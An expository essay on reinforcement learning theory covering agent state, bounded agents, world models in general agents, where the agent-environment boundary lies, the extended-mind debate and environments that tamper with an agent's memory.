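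An agent that updates its state one step at a time may have to store more than it needs for choosing its current action, because it must also compute its next state from what it has stored and the new observation. Suppose that an agent only ever needs to know whether its latest reading matches its first. The answer fits into one bit, but the agent cannot compute the next answer from that bit and a new reading, because the bit doesn't show what the first reading was. It has to store the first reading as well.

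The simplest design keeps a fixed number of recent observations. Lu and colleagues describe a simplified version of the deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that learned to play arcade games from images of the screen. Its neural network estimates the value of each action from the last few images. The agent also keeps the network's weights and a store of past experience for training.

Dong and colleagues divide the agent state into three parts by function. The *aleatoric state* summarises the agent's current situation. The *epistemic state* holds what the agent has learned about its environment. The *algorithmic state* holds things unrelated to the environment, such as a clock or a random number. In their service station example, the aleatoric state is a single bit that shows whether a customer is present. The epistemic state consists of a value estimate and a count for each combination of customer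 presence and service speed (fast or slow). The algorithmic state is the current time.

The distinction between situation and knowledge is not always sharp. If an agent suspects that its sensor is wired backwards, a modeller could treat the wiring as part of the world's current state or as a permanent fact to be learned. That choice determines which part of the agent state holds the belief.

### What a small state costs

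The agent that Dong and colleagues analyse uses a form of Q-learning, a method that maintains an estimate of the long-run value of each action in each state. At every step the agent does the following:

1. It takes the action with the highest estimate for its present aleatoric state.
2. It receives an observation and computes the reward and the new aleatoric state.
3. It moves the estimate for the action it took towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.
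4. It adds a bonus to the estimate, which shrinks as the agent tries the same action in the same state more often.

The bonus makes the agent optimistic about actions it has seldom tried, so it keeps experimenting. The agent also plans further ahead as it gathers data. Unlike the two simple agents in the service station, this agent learned in simulations that fast service attracts customers, and it raised its earnings, even though its aleatoric state omits the station's reputation.

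The performance guarantee depends on a quantity called *distortion*. Two histories can leave the agent in the same aleatoric state but differ in ways it has forgotten, so even if it takes the same next action after both, the best total reward then available may differ. Distortion is the largest such difference across planning horizons of a given length or longer. Dong and colleagues prove that the agent's average reward per step eventually falls short of the best possible by at most four times the distortion.

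No agent that chooses its actions by aleatoric state alone could do much better in general, since in some environments every such agent falls short by at least the distortion. Some standard planning methods can do far worse, because their loss can grow in proportion to the distortion multiplied by the *averaging time*, which is roughly how long a policy has to run before its average reward becomes apparent.

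The time the agent needs depends on the number of aleatoric states, the number of actions and the averaging time of the best policy the agent can represent. The size of the environment does not appear in the guarantee. If the distortion is zero, the total shortfall over T steps grows no faster than T^(4/5), apart from logarithmic factors. The bound on the average shortfall then shrinks as T^(−1/5), so halving it takes about 32 times as many steps.

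The guarantee is also easy to overrate. Rewards in this analysis lie between 0 and 1 per step, so a distortion of 0.25 permits the worst possible performance. Distortion compares totals over a long horizon, and such totals can easily differ by more than 0.25. In the service station, a ruined reputation may well reduce total reward by that much before it recovers, and if so, the theorem does not explain the agent's success there. The analysis also assumes a fixed rule for updating the aleatoric state. MuZero, which plays board games and arcade games, learns this rule, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not directly cover such agents.

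### When a fixed rule is not the best rule

An agent state that omits something relevant usually lacks the Markov property. Suppose the agent with the light keeps only its latest reading, which is "on". If the reading before it was also "on", the next one will be "on" with probability 0.76. If the reading before it was "off", the probability is 0.5. The agent's next state therefore depends on the earlier reading, which the agent hasn't kept.

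Every finite MDP with discounted rewards has an optimal policy that is both fixed and deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. An agent whose state is not Markov cannot count on this. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, gives a small case, which one can picture as two rooms that look the same and an exit. The agent has to take action a in the first room and action b in the second. Suppose that it sees only its present room and remembers nothing:

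- A fixed deterministic rule takes the same action in both rooms and never reaches the exit.
- A fixed random rule that tosses a coin between a and b reaches the exit eventually, with probability 1.
- A rule that varies with time, taking a at the first step and b at the second, reaches the exit in two steps.

*Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* has an example in which time-varying rules also do better than random ones. An agent starts in the first cell of a corridor, whose cells are numbered from 1. In each cell, one of two buttons gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to the next cell, while the other gives a reward of -1 and sends it back to the start. One button is correct in cells 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on at growing intervals, and the other is correct everywhere else. The agent sees only which of two colours its cell has. With a rule that varies over time, it can press the correct button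 at every step, for a total reward of 10 with a discount factor of 0.9. The best fixed deterministic rule based on colour gets two cells right, fails in the third and starts again, for a total of about 4. Fixed random rules did about as badly in simulation.

Once the rule may vary with time, randomness brings no further benefit. With the rules for all other steps held fixed, a random choice at one step earns an average of what the deterministic choices would earn, so at least one deterministic choice does at least as well. This argument does not apply to a rule that stays the same over time, because changing the choice at one step changes it at every other step with the same agent state.

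A designer who knows the environment can compute the best timetable of rules in advance, without following any particular run. The designer works with the probability of each combination of world state and agent state, which changes predictably from step to step once the rules are chosen. The problem resembles coordinating a team whose members cannot share everything they know, because the agent later lacks information that it had earlier.

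An agent that follows a time-varying rule needs a clock, which is a form of memory. Dong and colleagues would place it in the algorithmic state. If the clock counts as part of the agent state, the time-varying rule becomes a fixed rule with a larger state. A clock that counts up forever needs infinitely many states, which a bounded agent does not have. The advantage of time-varying rules therefore depends partly on whether the modeller includes the clock in the agent state.

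### Has the agent finished learning?

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) criticises the field's focus on modelling environments rather than agents, which it calls the "environment spotlight". The field has a standard model of an environment, the MDP, but none of an agent. Q-learning does not fill the gap, because it is only one way to build an agent. The paper also objects to treating learning as a search that ends when the agent finds a solution, and recommends studying agents that keep adapting.

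The bounded agent is one candidate for a standard model, but it makes the end of learning hard to define. In an MDP, an agent has converged when its behaviour in each environment state stops changing. A bounded agent's learned parameters are part of its agent state, and the policy that maps agent states to actions never changes. The agent learns only by moving from one agent state to another, so the MDP criterion, applied to agent states, would count every bounded agent as converged from the start.

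Abel and colleagues therefore propose two new definitions for bounded agents. The first concerns behaviour and uses the smallest number of agent states that would, at a given time, reproduce everything the agent might still do in its environment. This number can fall over time but never rise, and the agent's behaviour has converged when the number can fall no further. For example, an agent in the service station might alternate between fast and slow service for 100 steps and then serve fast forever. It needs 101 states at the start, one for each of those steps and one for all later steps. From step 100 onwards, it needs only one state.

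Under the second definition, performance has converged when it changes only if the agent's state changes. An agent's behaviour can converge without its performance converging. After step 100, the agent in the example stays in one state and always does the same thing, but its earnings may keep rising while the station's reputation recovers from the slow service.

Both definitions refer to the agent and the environment together. The same program may need many states in one environment and few in another, because most of the situations it could handle never come up there. Whether an agent has finished learning therefore depends on its environment as well as on the agent.

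### World models inside capable agents

The three-mode controller carries out its routine without estimating the hidden bit. An agent that can pursue many different goals in the same environment can forget less. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that the behaviour of any such agent encodes an approximation to the environment's transition probabilities, which they call a *world model*.

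The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities do not change over time.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent observes the state of the environment completely.
- The agent receives a goal and follows a deterministic policy for it.
- For every goal with up to n successive subgoals, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability.

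There are no assumptions about how the agent works inside or how it learned.

The proof extracts the model by offering the agent choices. Suppose a machine jams with probability 0.3 when the agent pulls a certain lever, and an investigator wants to find that probability. The investigator gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can press a red button and then pull the lever 50 times with at most k jams, or press a blue button and then pull it 50 times with more than k jams. A capable agent presses the button for the alternative that is more likely to succeed, so it presses blue if k is 5 and red if k is 25. The investigator varies k until the agent switches buttons, which happens near k = 15, giving an estimate of 15/50, or 0.3.

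An agent that is less than perfect may switch a little too early or too late. For a true probability P, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Fifty pulls of the lever make a goal with 101 subgoals, counting each pull, each outcome and the button. With P = 0.3 and a failure rate δ of 10%, the error is at most about 0.07 for 101 subgoals and about 0.02 for 1,001. Agents that can handle longer goals must therefore encode more accurate models. The error can still be large relative to a very small probability, so an imperfect agent need not have learned about rare events.

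Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that violate the last assumption. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and more accurate for agents that could handle longer goals.

The result depends on the agent looking ahead. A second theorem shows that even an optimal *myopic* agent, which cares only about what happens immediately after its next action, need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. The proof constructs a policy that is optimal for any value of the probability in question.

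The word "contain" in the title deserves some caution. The theorem shows that someone who can give the agent enough goals could work out the transition probabilities from its choices. It does not show that the agent stores those probabilities in any recognisable form or uses them to plan, as Richens and colleagues point out. They also left open what happens when the agent does not observe the environment's state.

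Cifuentes extends the theorem to random policies and to partial observability. For random policies, the failure rate must be below one half. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between the red and blue buttons, and then does its best, succeeds at least half as often as an optimal agent, but its choices carry no information about the lever. Cifuentes also shows that, for deterministic agents, goals with only two alternative sequences of subgoals are enough to recover the model, so the agent has to master far fewer goals.

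The extension to partial observability is stranger, since it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals in the proof refer to hidden states and have no deadline. After the agent presses the first button, acting at random works as well as any other strategy, because the agent will eventually pull the lever often enough, and the number of jams depends only on the lever. The agent can therefore achieve its goal without ever finding out that it has. It needs the knowledge that the theorem attributes to it only to choose the first button.

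If all states look the same and nobody tells the agent whether it succeeded, its experience contains no evidence about the lever, so it must have received the probability from its designer or been lucky. Cifuentes notes that this oddity disappears if the goals refer to observations instead, but then the conclusion no longer holds, because an agent can be optimal without knowing the transition probabilities of the underlying world. A time penalty might also make the result false, since acting at random would no longer be optimal.

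Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, conclude that in a partially observable environment, an agent that is optimal for a sufficiently rich class of goals must encode a predictive model of its observations. They assume that the environment can be reset, so an investigator can recreate the same history and query the agent again. An approximate recreation of the agent's situation adds a small, bounded error but requires exponentially fewer samples.

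One could reasonably demand only a model of observations from such an agent, because no goal about observations could require it to know whether the lamp program or the counter program is running. However, the assumption about resets is strong, and an agent with a single uninterrupted history, like AIXI, does not satisfy it.

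## What changes when the boundary is moved?

The interface was given in the models so far, but someone building a robot must decide whether its camera, motors and image-cleaning software belong to the agent or to the environment. The decision may not change the robot's behaviour, but it affects which behaviour counts as optimal and how large the robot's mistakes appear.

### What the agent can change at will

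*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, gives the general rule that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is part of its environment (chapter "Finite Markov Decision Processes").

This usually puts the boundary well inside the body. A robot's controller can choose the voltage it sends to a motor, but how far the arm then moves also depends on load and friction. Motors, mechanical linkages and sensors therefore belong to the environment, as do a person's muscles, skeleton and sense organs. In one of the textbook's examples, a robot collects empty drinks cans in an office. The learning agent inside it observes only whether the battery is high or low, and chooses between searching, waiting and recharging. The battery, the arm and even the navigation software are part of the agent's environment.

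The rule concerns control, not knowledge. An agent may know exactly how its environment works and still have a hard problem, like a person with a Rubik's cube.

Sutton and Barto also place the computation of reward outside the agent, even when it happens inside the same body. Reward defines the agent's task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. Satinder Singh, Andrew Barto and colleagues developed this idea in more detail in their work on intrinsic motivation, which covers rewards such as those for curiosity. They split the environment into the *external environment*, which is the world around the organism, and the *internal environment*, which contains the mechanism that generates reward. The agent is then only the part of the organism that makes decisions. This makes it easy to describe why food rewards a hungry animal more than a full one, since their internal environments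 differ. The model also resembles the one with a separate goal system, which Legg and Hutter considered the most accurate.

The rule is less clear when applied to learning. A Q-learning agent cannot set its value estimates arbitrarily, because a fixed procedure updates them, yet most models include these estimates in the agent state. Taken literally, the rule would leave the agent with little more than its choice of action.

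Sutton and Barto let the boundary vary with the purpose of the model. A driver's actions could be movements of the pedals and steering wheel, forces on the tyres, muscle twitches, or choices of where to go. They ask the reader, as an exercise, whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these. In a complicated robot, several agents may operate at once, and a high-level agent's decision may be part of what a lower-level agent observes.

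The textbook chapter *Agents and Environments* distinguishes a command from the resulting action. An agent may order 12 rolls of paper at $2.10 and not get them, because the shop has run out or the price has changed. By Sutton and Barto's rule, only the order is the agent's action, and the purchase happens in the environment.

In *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, Gupta (2024) suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can change as an agent gains control and understanding of its environment. For instance, a learner driver might first choose how far to turn the wheel and later simply choose a lane. The change in control fits Sutton and Barto's rule, but they would not move the boundary just because the agent understands more.

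Software that processes raw signals is harder to place on one side of the boundary than hardware is. Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, observe that the standard framework assumes a world that already has the Markov property, whereas in deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, the agent must construct a Markov state internally. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) uses a function, such as a camera, that determines which signals reach the agent. The paper assigns this function to the part of the environment that the designer controls, but also includes it among the three components that define the agent.

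### A filter on either side

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) examines what follows from the choice of boundary. Its main example is an agent that learns arcade games from the screen. The game produces a high-resolution image, which programmers commonly shrink before passing it to a neural network. The same program can be described with the shrinking as part of the environment, which then outputs small images, or as part of the agent, which then receives large ones.

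The two descriptions differ in what the network is supposed to learn. The *optimal value* Q\* of a state and action is the expected total reward if the agent takes that action and acts optimally from then on. Suppose shrinking the image erases a small missile. Two large images with different optimal values, one with the missile and one without, then become the same small image with a single optimal value.

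In a one-step example, the world is in state A or state B with equal probability, and a filter turns both states into the same signal. A safe action gives a reward of 0.6 in either state. A risky action gives 1 in A and 0 in B, for an average of 0.5. The machine chooses its action from the filtered signal and cannot tell the states apart, so it does best by always taking the safe action.

If the filter belongs to the environment, there is only one possible observation, and always playing safe is optimal. If the filter belongs to the agent, the environment's output distinguishes A from B. The optimal behaviour is then to take the risky action in A and the safe one in B, which earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. The machine still plays safe and earns 0.6, which is now 0.2 below the optimum.

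| | Filter in the environment | Filter in the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Always safe | Risky in A, safe in B |
| Optimal average reward | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Reward from always playing safe | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Shortfall | 0 | 0.2 |
| Mean squared error of the machine's estimates | 0 | 0.125 |
| Reward that a standard theorem guarantees | 0.6 | −0.2 |

The reward from always playing safe is the same in both columns. As Jiang notes, anyone can estimate the average reward of a fixed policy by running it many times, without deciding where the boundary is. The optimal reward differs because the boundary determines which policies are available.

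Both descriptions are useful. An engineer who could replace the filter would want to know that a perfect one is worth 0.2 per decision. But it would be unfair to blame a learning algorithm for this shortfall if it has to work with the existing filter.

The last two rows of the table concern what the machine has learned. Suppose it estimates that the safe action yields 0.6 and the risky one 0.5. With the filter in the environment, both estimates are exactly right. With the filter in the agent, the estimate for the risky action is wrong by 0.5 in each state. If half of the training data come from the risky action, the mean squared error is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125.

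Jiang gives a standard type of guarantee for one-step problems:

reward of the learned policy ≥ optimal reward − 2√( C(ε + ε′) )

Here ε is the error from imperfect fitting, and ε′ is the smallest mean squared error that any available estimate could have. The constant C is 2 if the training data contain two actions equally often. With perfect fitting, the guarantee in the example is 0.6 if the filter is in the environment, and 0.8 − 2√(2 × 0.125) = −0.2 if it is in the agent. A guarantee of −0.2 is useless when no reward is below 0. In Jiang's own example, the agent has only one action and cannot make a mistake, but the guarantee still drops from 0.5 to −0.5 when the boundary moves.

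Problems with many steps have a similar difficulty. The value of an action should equal the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, and the *Bellman error* measures how far a set of estimates departs from this. Sutton and Barto constructed examples in which even infinite data are not enough to determine the Bellman error of a given set of estimates. Jiang considers this result obvious, because moving the boundary can change the Bellman error without changing the data.

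Data also cannot show whether the estimates are right for each state. In the filter example, half the time the risky action gives a reward of 1, as it would if a coin toss decided the reward. Jiang proves a similar result for learners that see the full state, when there are so many states that the same one is unlikely to come up twice. Each state then gives only one result, which could be due to chance or to some detail of that state. An experimenter who could put the world back into exactly the same state could find out which by repeating the action, but what counts as "the same state" depends on the boundary.

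### An environment without chance

A modeller can place the boundary so that actions have no random outcomes. A computer game, for example, takes its random events from a pseudorandom generator, a program whose output looks random but is determined by its internal condition. If the state includes that condition, each action in a given state has only one possible outcome. Any reinforcement learning problem has an equivalent in which the initial state contains all the random numbers that the environment will use. Jiang calls this choice "boundary 0".

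Some learning algorithms work only in deterministic environments, where they are more reliable than the usual methods. Treating a random environment as deterministic in order to use them makes their learning target the values of an agent that knows every future dice roll. An agent that sees only the screen cannot represent those values.

The same mismatch can affect planners. Monte Carlo tree search tries many continuations from the current state, so it has to restore that state repeatedly. Copying the game's entire memory is convenient, but the copy includes the pseudorandom generator, so the planner's simulations reveal how each action will turn out. Replaying the same actions and observations from the start restores only what a player could have known. Researchers have trained neural networks to imitate planners that copy the memory, although the networks receive only the screen as input.

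Jiang constructs a case in which such an expert's demonstrations are useless. An agent's early actions determine the probability p, at least one half, of receiving a reward of 1 at the end. Jiang replaces this final chance event with a random move to one of two states, each with its own correct last action. The expert can tell these states apart, so it always picks the correct last action and earns 1 whatever p is. It has no reason to raise p, so its early actions may be arbitrary. The learner cannot tell the states apart and needs a high p, but the demonstrations don't show how to raise it.

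### A guarantee for every boundary

Jiang's solution is an analysis whose assumptions and conclusions hold or fail together under every boundary. He applies it to Fitted Q-Iteration, a forerunner of the deep Q-network that learns from a fixed set of records. Each record consists of a state s, an action a, the reward r and the next state s′. The algorithm has a set F of candidate value functions, and runs as follows:

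1. It starts with any function f in F.
2. For every record, it computes a target, r + γ maxₐ′ f(s′, a′), where γ is the discount factor. Q-learning uses the same kind of target.
3. It replaces f with the function in F that has the smallest mean squared difference from the targets.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 many times, and then always takes the action to which the final function assigns the highest value.

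The algorithm uses a state only to compute the number f(s, a). This number is the same whether the image is shrunk before it reaches f or as part of f, so moving the boundary does not change what the algorithm does.

The usual performance guarantee does depend on the boundary. It assumes that for every f in F, F also contains the function that gives the exact expected target for each state and action. In the filter example, this assumption fails if the filter belongs to the agent, because the machine's estimates cannot differ between A and B.

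Jiang allows assumptions to refer to states and actions only through the values of functions in F, averaged over data that could naturally arise. He concedes that this criterion is not perfectly rigorous. An assumption about the expected reward in one particular state would violate it, because the boundary determines what counts as one state. He replaces the usual assumptions with two others:

- **Coverage.** The training data must be varied enough to reveal differences between functions in F. For any two of them, the mean squared difference in any situation that the candidate policies could bring about is at most C times the mean squared difference on the training data.
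- **Correct averages.** For every f in F, there is a function g in F whose average equals the average target computed from f, in all of those situations. Minimising squared error must also lead to g. For any other function in F, the excess of its squared error over that of g must equal its mean squared difference from g.

The function g can be wrong in individual states and still meet the condition if its errors cancel out. The machine's estimate of 0.5 for the risky action is too low by 0.5 in A and too high by 0.5 in B, so it is correct on average and meets the condition under both boundaries.

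Jiang then proves that repeatedly replacing f with g leads to a function f\* that no longer changes in any relevant average. This function takes the place of Q\* in the guarantee:

reward of the learned policy ≥ reward of the policy based on f\* − (2/(1 − γ)) × ( √(Cε)/(1 − γ) + γᵏ V )

Here ε is the largest fitting error in any round, k is the number of functions in the sequence, and V is the largest possible total reward. Better fitting shrinks the ε term, and more rounds shrink the γᵏ term. In the filter example with perfect fitting, the guarantee is 0.6 under both boundaries.

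The new assumptions can also be checked in principle, since averages over data are easy to estimate. But checking them for every function and every situation would take a lot of computation, and Jiang leaves a practical method to future work.

The disadvantage is that the guarantee compares the learned policy only with what the functions in F can express, so it leaves out the loss of 0.2 caused by the filter. An engineer deciding whether to buy a better sensor still needs an analysis that depends on the boundary. Jiang does not want to abandon such analyses either, and adds that their stronger assumptions make the mathematics easier.

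### Other learners in the environment

Moving a second agent across the boundary can make a fixed world appear to change. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws the boundary between agent and environment separately for each agent. An agent's environment includes the other agents, along with wind and gravity.

Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, works out the consequences when those other agents learn. Two agents play a game whose rules P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) give the probability of the next state after both have acted. In episode e, the second agent, or *peer*, follows the policy πₑ. If the modeller treats the peer as part of the environment, the transition probabilities for the first agent are

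Pₑ(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) πₑ(a₂ | s), summed over all actions a₂ of the peer

Suppose a gate opens only when the peer pulls a lever. The peer pulls it 90% of the time at first, and 20% of the time after learning a different routine. For the first agent, the probability that the gate opens has fallen from 0.9 to 0.2. The first agent's environment is therefore non-stationary, even though the game itself is *stationary*, meaning that its rules do not change over time.

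Malenfant measures such changes with a *variation budget*, which adds up the largest change in transition probabilities and the largest change in expected reward from each episode to the next. The change in the lever's transition probabilities contributes |0.9 − 0.2| + |0.1 − 0.8| = 1.4, out of a possible 2.

These changes can make a learned routine obsolete. In a task with a key and a locked door, an agent working alone must find the key, reach the door and open it. If a peer learns to fetch the key, the agent can succeed without finding it. Malenfant calls the sequences of steps common to all successful attempts the *invariant core*. The core can shrink abruptly, because a step drops out as soon as the peer makes it possible to succeed without that step, even if such successes are rare.

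The share of successful attempts that contain a given step changes more gradually. If the peer's policy changes in each episode by at most an amount proportional to its learning rate η, a share that starts above a chosen threshold stays above it for a number of episodes at least proportional to 1/η. In a foraging game with learning peers, Malenfant found that a fall in this share predicted failure better than a fall in the agent's reward did, with an average precision of 0.97 against 0.74, where 1 is perfect. But this was an exploratory analysis of eight pairs of agents, and the measure Malenfant had specified in advance scored only 0.53.

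The boundary seems to stay around the first agent while the peer outside it changes its behaviour, though Malenfant describes the boundary itself as drifting. The environment becomes stationary again if the modeller treats both agents as one system or includes the peer's policy and learning process in the hidden world state. The second choice gives the first agent a partial observability problem, in which it must infer from its observations what the peer is currently doing.

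### Sensors with two sides

A sensor does not have to belong entirely to the agent or entirely to the environment. Csaky (2026), in *Prediction and Empowerment*, a working draft, uses the term *bridge interface* for any channel through which an agent senses or acts. Each has settings that the agent controls and conditions that the world controls:

| | Controlled by the agent | Controlled by the world |
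|---|---|---|
| A person looking | Direction of gaze | Lighting, obstructions |
| A person gripping | Grip, posture | Friction, contact |
| An AI system searching a database | Form of the query | Permission to access it |
| An AI system using a tool | Choice of tool | Authorisation, rate limits |

In Csaky's equations, an observation depends on the world state, the agent's sensor settings, the world's conditions for the sensor, and noise. The effect of an action depends on the action, the agent's actuator settings, and the world's conditions for the actuator.

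A POMDP can already represent all this, with the settings as additional actions and the conditions as part of the world state. Sutton and Barto's rule would divide them the same way. Csaky's notation adds an explicit account of why an agent fails to observe something. A POMDP's observation function may give only the probability of a blank image, without separate variables for whether the camera points the wrong way and whether a closed door blocks its view. The agent can turn the camera by changing a setting, but it has to act on the world to open the door.

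Csaky measures in bits the information the agent still needs. In the filter example, the machine lacks one bit before it acts because it cannot distinguish between two equally likely states. Any additional sensor that identifies the machine's state must supply at least one bit.

An action that makes a sensor usable may itself reveal nothing. In one of Csaky's test problems, the agent has to identify four hidden bits and must first enable a sensor. An agent that values only the information it gains in the next step has no reason to enable the sensor, so it guesses among 16 possibilities and succeeds about 6% of the time. Csaky's method also rewards the agent for making the sensor usable, and this agent always succeeds. Csaky designed the problem to expose this failure and gave both agents an exact model of the environment, so the result does not show how often the failure would occur in practice.

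Good predictions do not prove that an agent has observed anything, because the agent can make the world predictable by changing it. An agent that switches on a light can correctly predict that the light will be on without having observed whether it was on before.

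## Is memory part of the agent or part of the world?

Suppose an agent writes what it has seen in a notebook and rereads its notes before it acts. The notes function as agent state because the agent keeps them to guide its actions. But the agent receives them as it does any other observation, and they are stored in the world, where rain or another person can alter them.

A modeller can treat an agent's notebook as part of the world or as part of the agent. If the notebook is outside the agent's boundary, writing in it is an action, the page is part of the world state, and reading it produces an observation. If the notebook is inside the boundary, writing in it is part of the rule that updates the agent state, and the page is not an observation.

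Whether memory counts as part of the agent or part of the world affects which results apply. In the earlier example, two identical-looking rooms require action a and then action b, so no fixed deterministic rule works without memory. Suppose the agent also has a blank page that it can tick whenever it acts. The rule "if the page is blank, take a and tick the page; if it has a tick, take b" then reaches the exit in two steps. If the page is part of the world, this is a fixed rule that uses only the latest observation, but if the page is part of the agent, it is a rule for an agent with one bit of memory.

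### Otto's notebook

The philosophy paper *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues that a notebook can be part of its owner's mind. It compares two people who want to visit a museum. Inga recalls that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too.

Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believed it before he opened his notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for Inga. They also imagine a twin who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards but has a notebook that gives the address as 51st Street. The twin walks to 51st Street, so the two men have different beliefs even though their brains are the same.

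Clark and Chalmers consider the objection that Otto perceives his notebook, while Inga remembers. They answer that this assumes the notebook is outside Otto's mind, which is the point in dispute. If Otto and the notebook form one system, reading moves information from one part of the system to another. In formal models too, whether reading from memory is an observation depends on where the boundary is, so it cannot determine where the boundary should be.

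Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case convincing. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook, its contents are easy to get at, he automatically accepts what he reads, and he accepted it when he wrote it down. They are unsure whether the last feature is necessary. That feature matters if someone tampers with the notebook, because a forged entry could have the other three. They ask whether Otto would believe a forged entry, but do not answer.

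Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, object that being connected to a system does not make something part of it. Nerve cells make muscles contract without being part of the muscles. If connection were enough, they argue, a mathematician's pencil would be thinking about arithmetic. They propose instead that a state is cognitive only if it has some meaning that does not derive from convention. The ink in Otto's notebook fails this test because it means "53rd Street" only by convention. They admit that psychology has no established theory of what cognition is.

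In *Is external memory memory?*, Michaelian (2012) compares the notebook with what psychologists know about human memory. People store information they never believed, reconstruct memories when they recall them, and often reject what comes to mind. Human memory therefore lacks most of the features on Clark and Chalmers' list. Michaelian concludes that a notebook is not memory, since its purpose is to preserve information unchanged, but he allows that it might still be part of the mind.

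A modeller doesn't have to decide what counts as cognitive, because the definition of agent state concerns only what a memory store does for the agent. Treating a notebook and a brain alike doesn't settle where the boundary lies, since both could be outside the agent. Clark and Chalmers mention Herbert Simon's suggestion that even internal memory is an external resource that the real inner processes search, but they object that this would make the mind too small.

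Automatic acceptance is the feature that matters most in a formal model. Suppose the agent starts with even odds that the light is on, and the notebook records a single "on" reading from the sensor, which is right 80% of the time. If the agent accepts the note as its own memory, it believes that the light is on with probability 0.8. If it treats the note as an observation, it must also consider how the note got there. With a 10% chance that someone has reversed the entry, the probability of finding "on" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 if the light is on and 0.26 if it is off, so the agent believes that the light is on with probability 0.74.

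### An agent that already remembers everything

The notebook helped in the two rooms because the agent had no other memory. Alexander, in *Private memory confers no advantage*, considers agents that remember every past action and percept and also have a private store that the environment cannot see. He proves that for each such agent, some agent without the private store produces every possible history with the same probability in every environment, so the two agents earn the same expected reward.

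The proof replaces the private store with calculation. If h is the history so far, the new agent takes action a with probability

π′(a | h) = P(h followed by a) / P(h)

where P is the probability that the original agent would choose the actions in question, given the percepts. For example, an agent might privately toss a coin at the start and then always press left after heads and always right after tails. Its replacement chooses its first action at random and then repeats it, since the first action reveals how the coin fell.

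Alexander notes that the calculation can take exponentially longer as the history grows, so private memory still has practical advantages. The theorem also excludes environments that can simulate the agent, and it assumes that the agent's memory is truly private. He points out that the human hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, is not private, because it is part of the world and other people can observe or modify it.

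### When the world can rewrite the memory

AIXI's record of its history is complete and correct by assumption. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, drop this assumption and let the environment alter the agent's memory, though not its program. At each step, the environment's output oₜ is the agent's entire next memory:

mₜ₊₁ = oₜ

Observation and agent state are therefore the same thing in this model. The environment can keep the record accurate by adding the latest action and observation to the old one, but it can also supply any other record.

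Orseau and Ring call a record *true* if it always contains one action-observation pair for every step so far and each version begins with the whole previous version. They call any other record *counterfeit*.

An agent with a deterministic policy can detect some false records by working out what it would have done after each recorded observation. If the record shows a different action, it is false. But an environment can evade this test, for instance by letting the record grow by ten steps, deleting the last five, changing the last remaining observation and repeating the process. Every recorded action still fits the agent's policy. After 1,000 steps, the record covers only about 500, and the environment has altered it about 100 times. Orseau and Ring use this method to prove that the number of undetected alterations can grow in proportion to time. The environment also keeps the agent's reactions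 from the deleted steps, so it can learn more about the agent than the agent can detect.

A reliable watch would reveal that steps were missing. Orseau and Ring argue, without a full proof, that some agents could still be deceived indefinitely. In certain environments, an agent that seeks reward or accurate predictions eventually behaves in a way that a program can compute. The environment could then compute how the agent would have acted in a different past, and keep switching between two complete false records, such as one in which every observation is 0 and one in which every observation is 1. An agent that seeks knowledge seems safer, because no environment can consistently predict its actions. Encrypting the record would not always help, because in some environments the agent cannot write to its own memory.

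Orseau and Ring also prove that some environments require random behaviour. In a version with two actions, the environment works as follows:

1. It gives the agent the same memory at the second and third steps, with no reward.
2. It notes which action the agent takes at the second step.
3. From the third step onwards, it pays a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes the other action. Otherwise it pays nothing and restores the same memory.

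A deterministic agent always takes the same action from the same memory, so it never earns any reward. An agent that tosses a coin at every step earns an average reward of 1/2 per step.

This result depends on what the environment controls. If a deterministic agent had a clock that the environment could not reset, it could take one action at the second step and the other at every later step, and earn 1 every time. In the corridor example, an agent with a clock also did not need randomness.

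An agent that knows its memory can be tampered with has to treat that memory as evidence about its environment. Orseau and Ring give each possible memory a probability by considering every program and every time step at which that memory could appear, with less weight for later steps. However, the memory may depend on the agent's past actions, which depended on earlier memories, and so on. To stop this regress, they average over all possible sequences of actions.

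That average can give too little weight to the possibility that a record is accurate. Suppose an agent with two actions, 0 and 1, finds twenty 1s in its memory. One hypothesis is that the environment records the agent's actions. Only one of about a million possible sequences of twenty actions would produce this memory, so the hypothesis gets very little weight, even if the agent's policy is always to choose 1. Orseau and Ring accept that there may be no perfect way to assign such probabilities.

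### Trails and signposts

The environment can also reduce what an agent has to remember. John Martin and colleagues formalise this in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*. An observation o is an *artifact* of a different observation o′ if the agent can observe o only after observing o′. In their example, Alice folds the corner of a page when she stops reading. Whenever she sees the folded page, she knows she saw it unfolded before.

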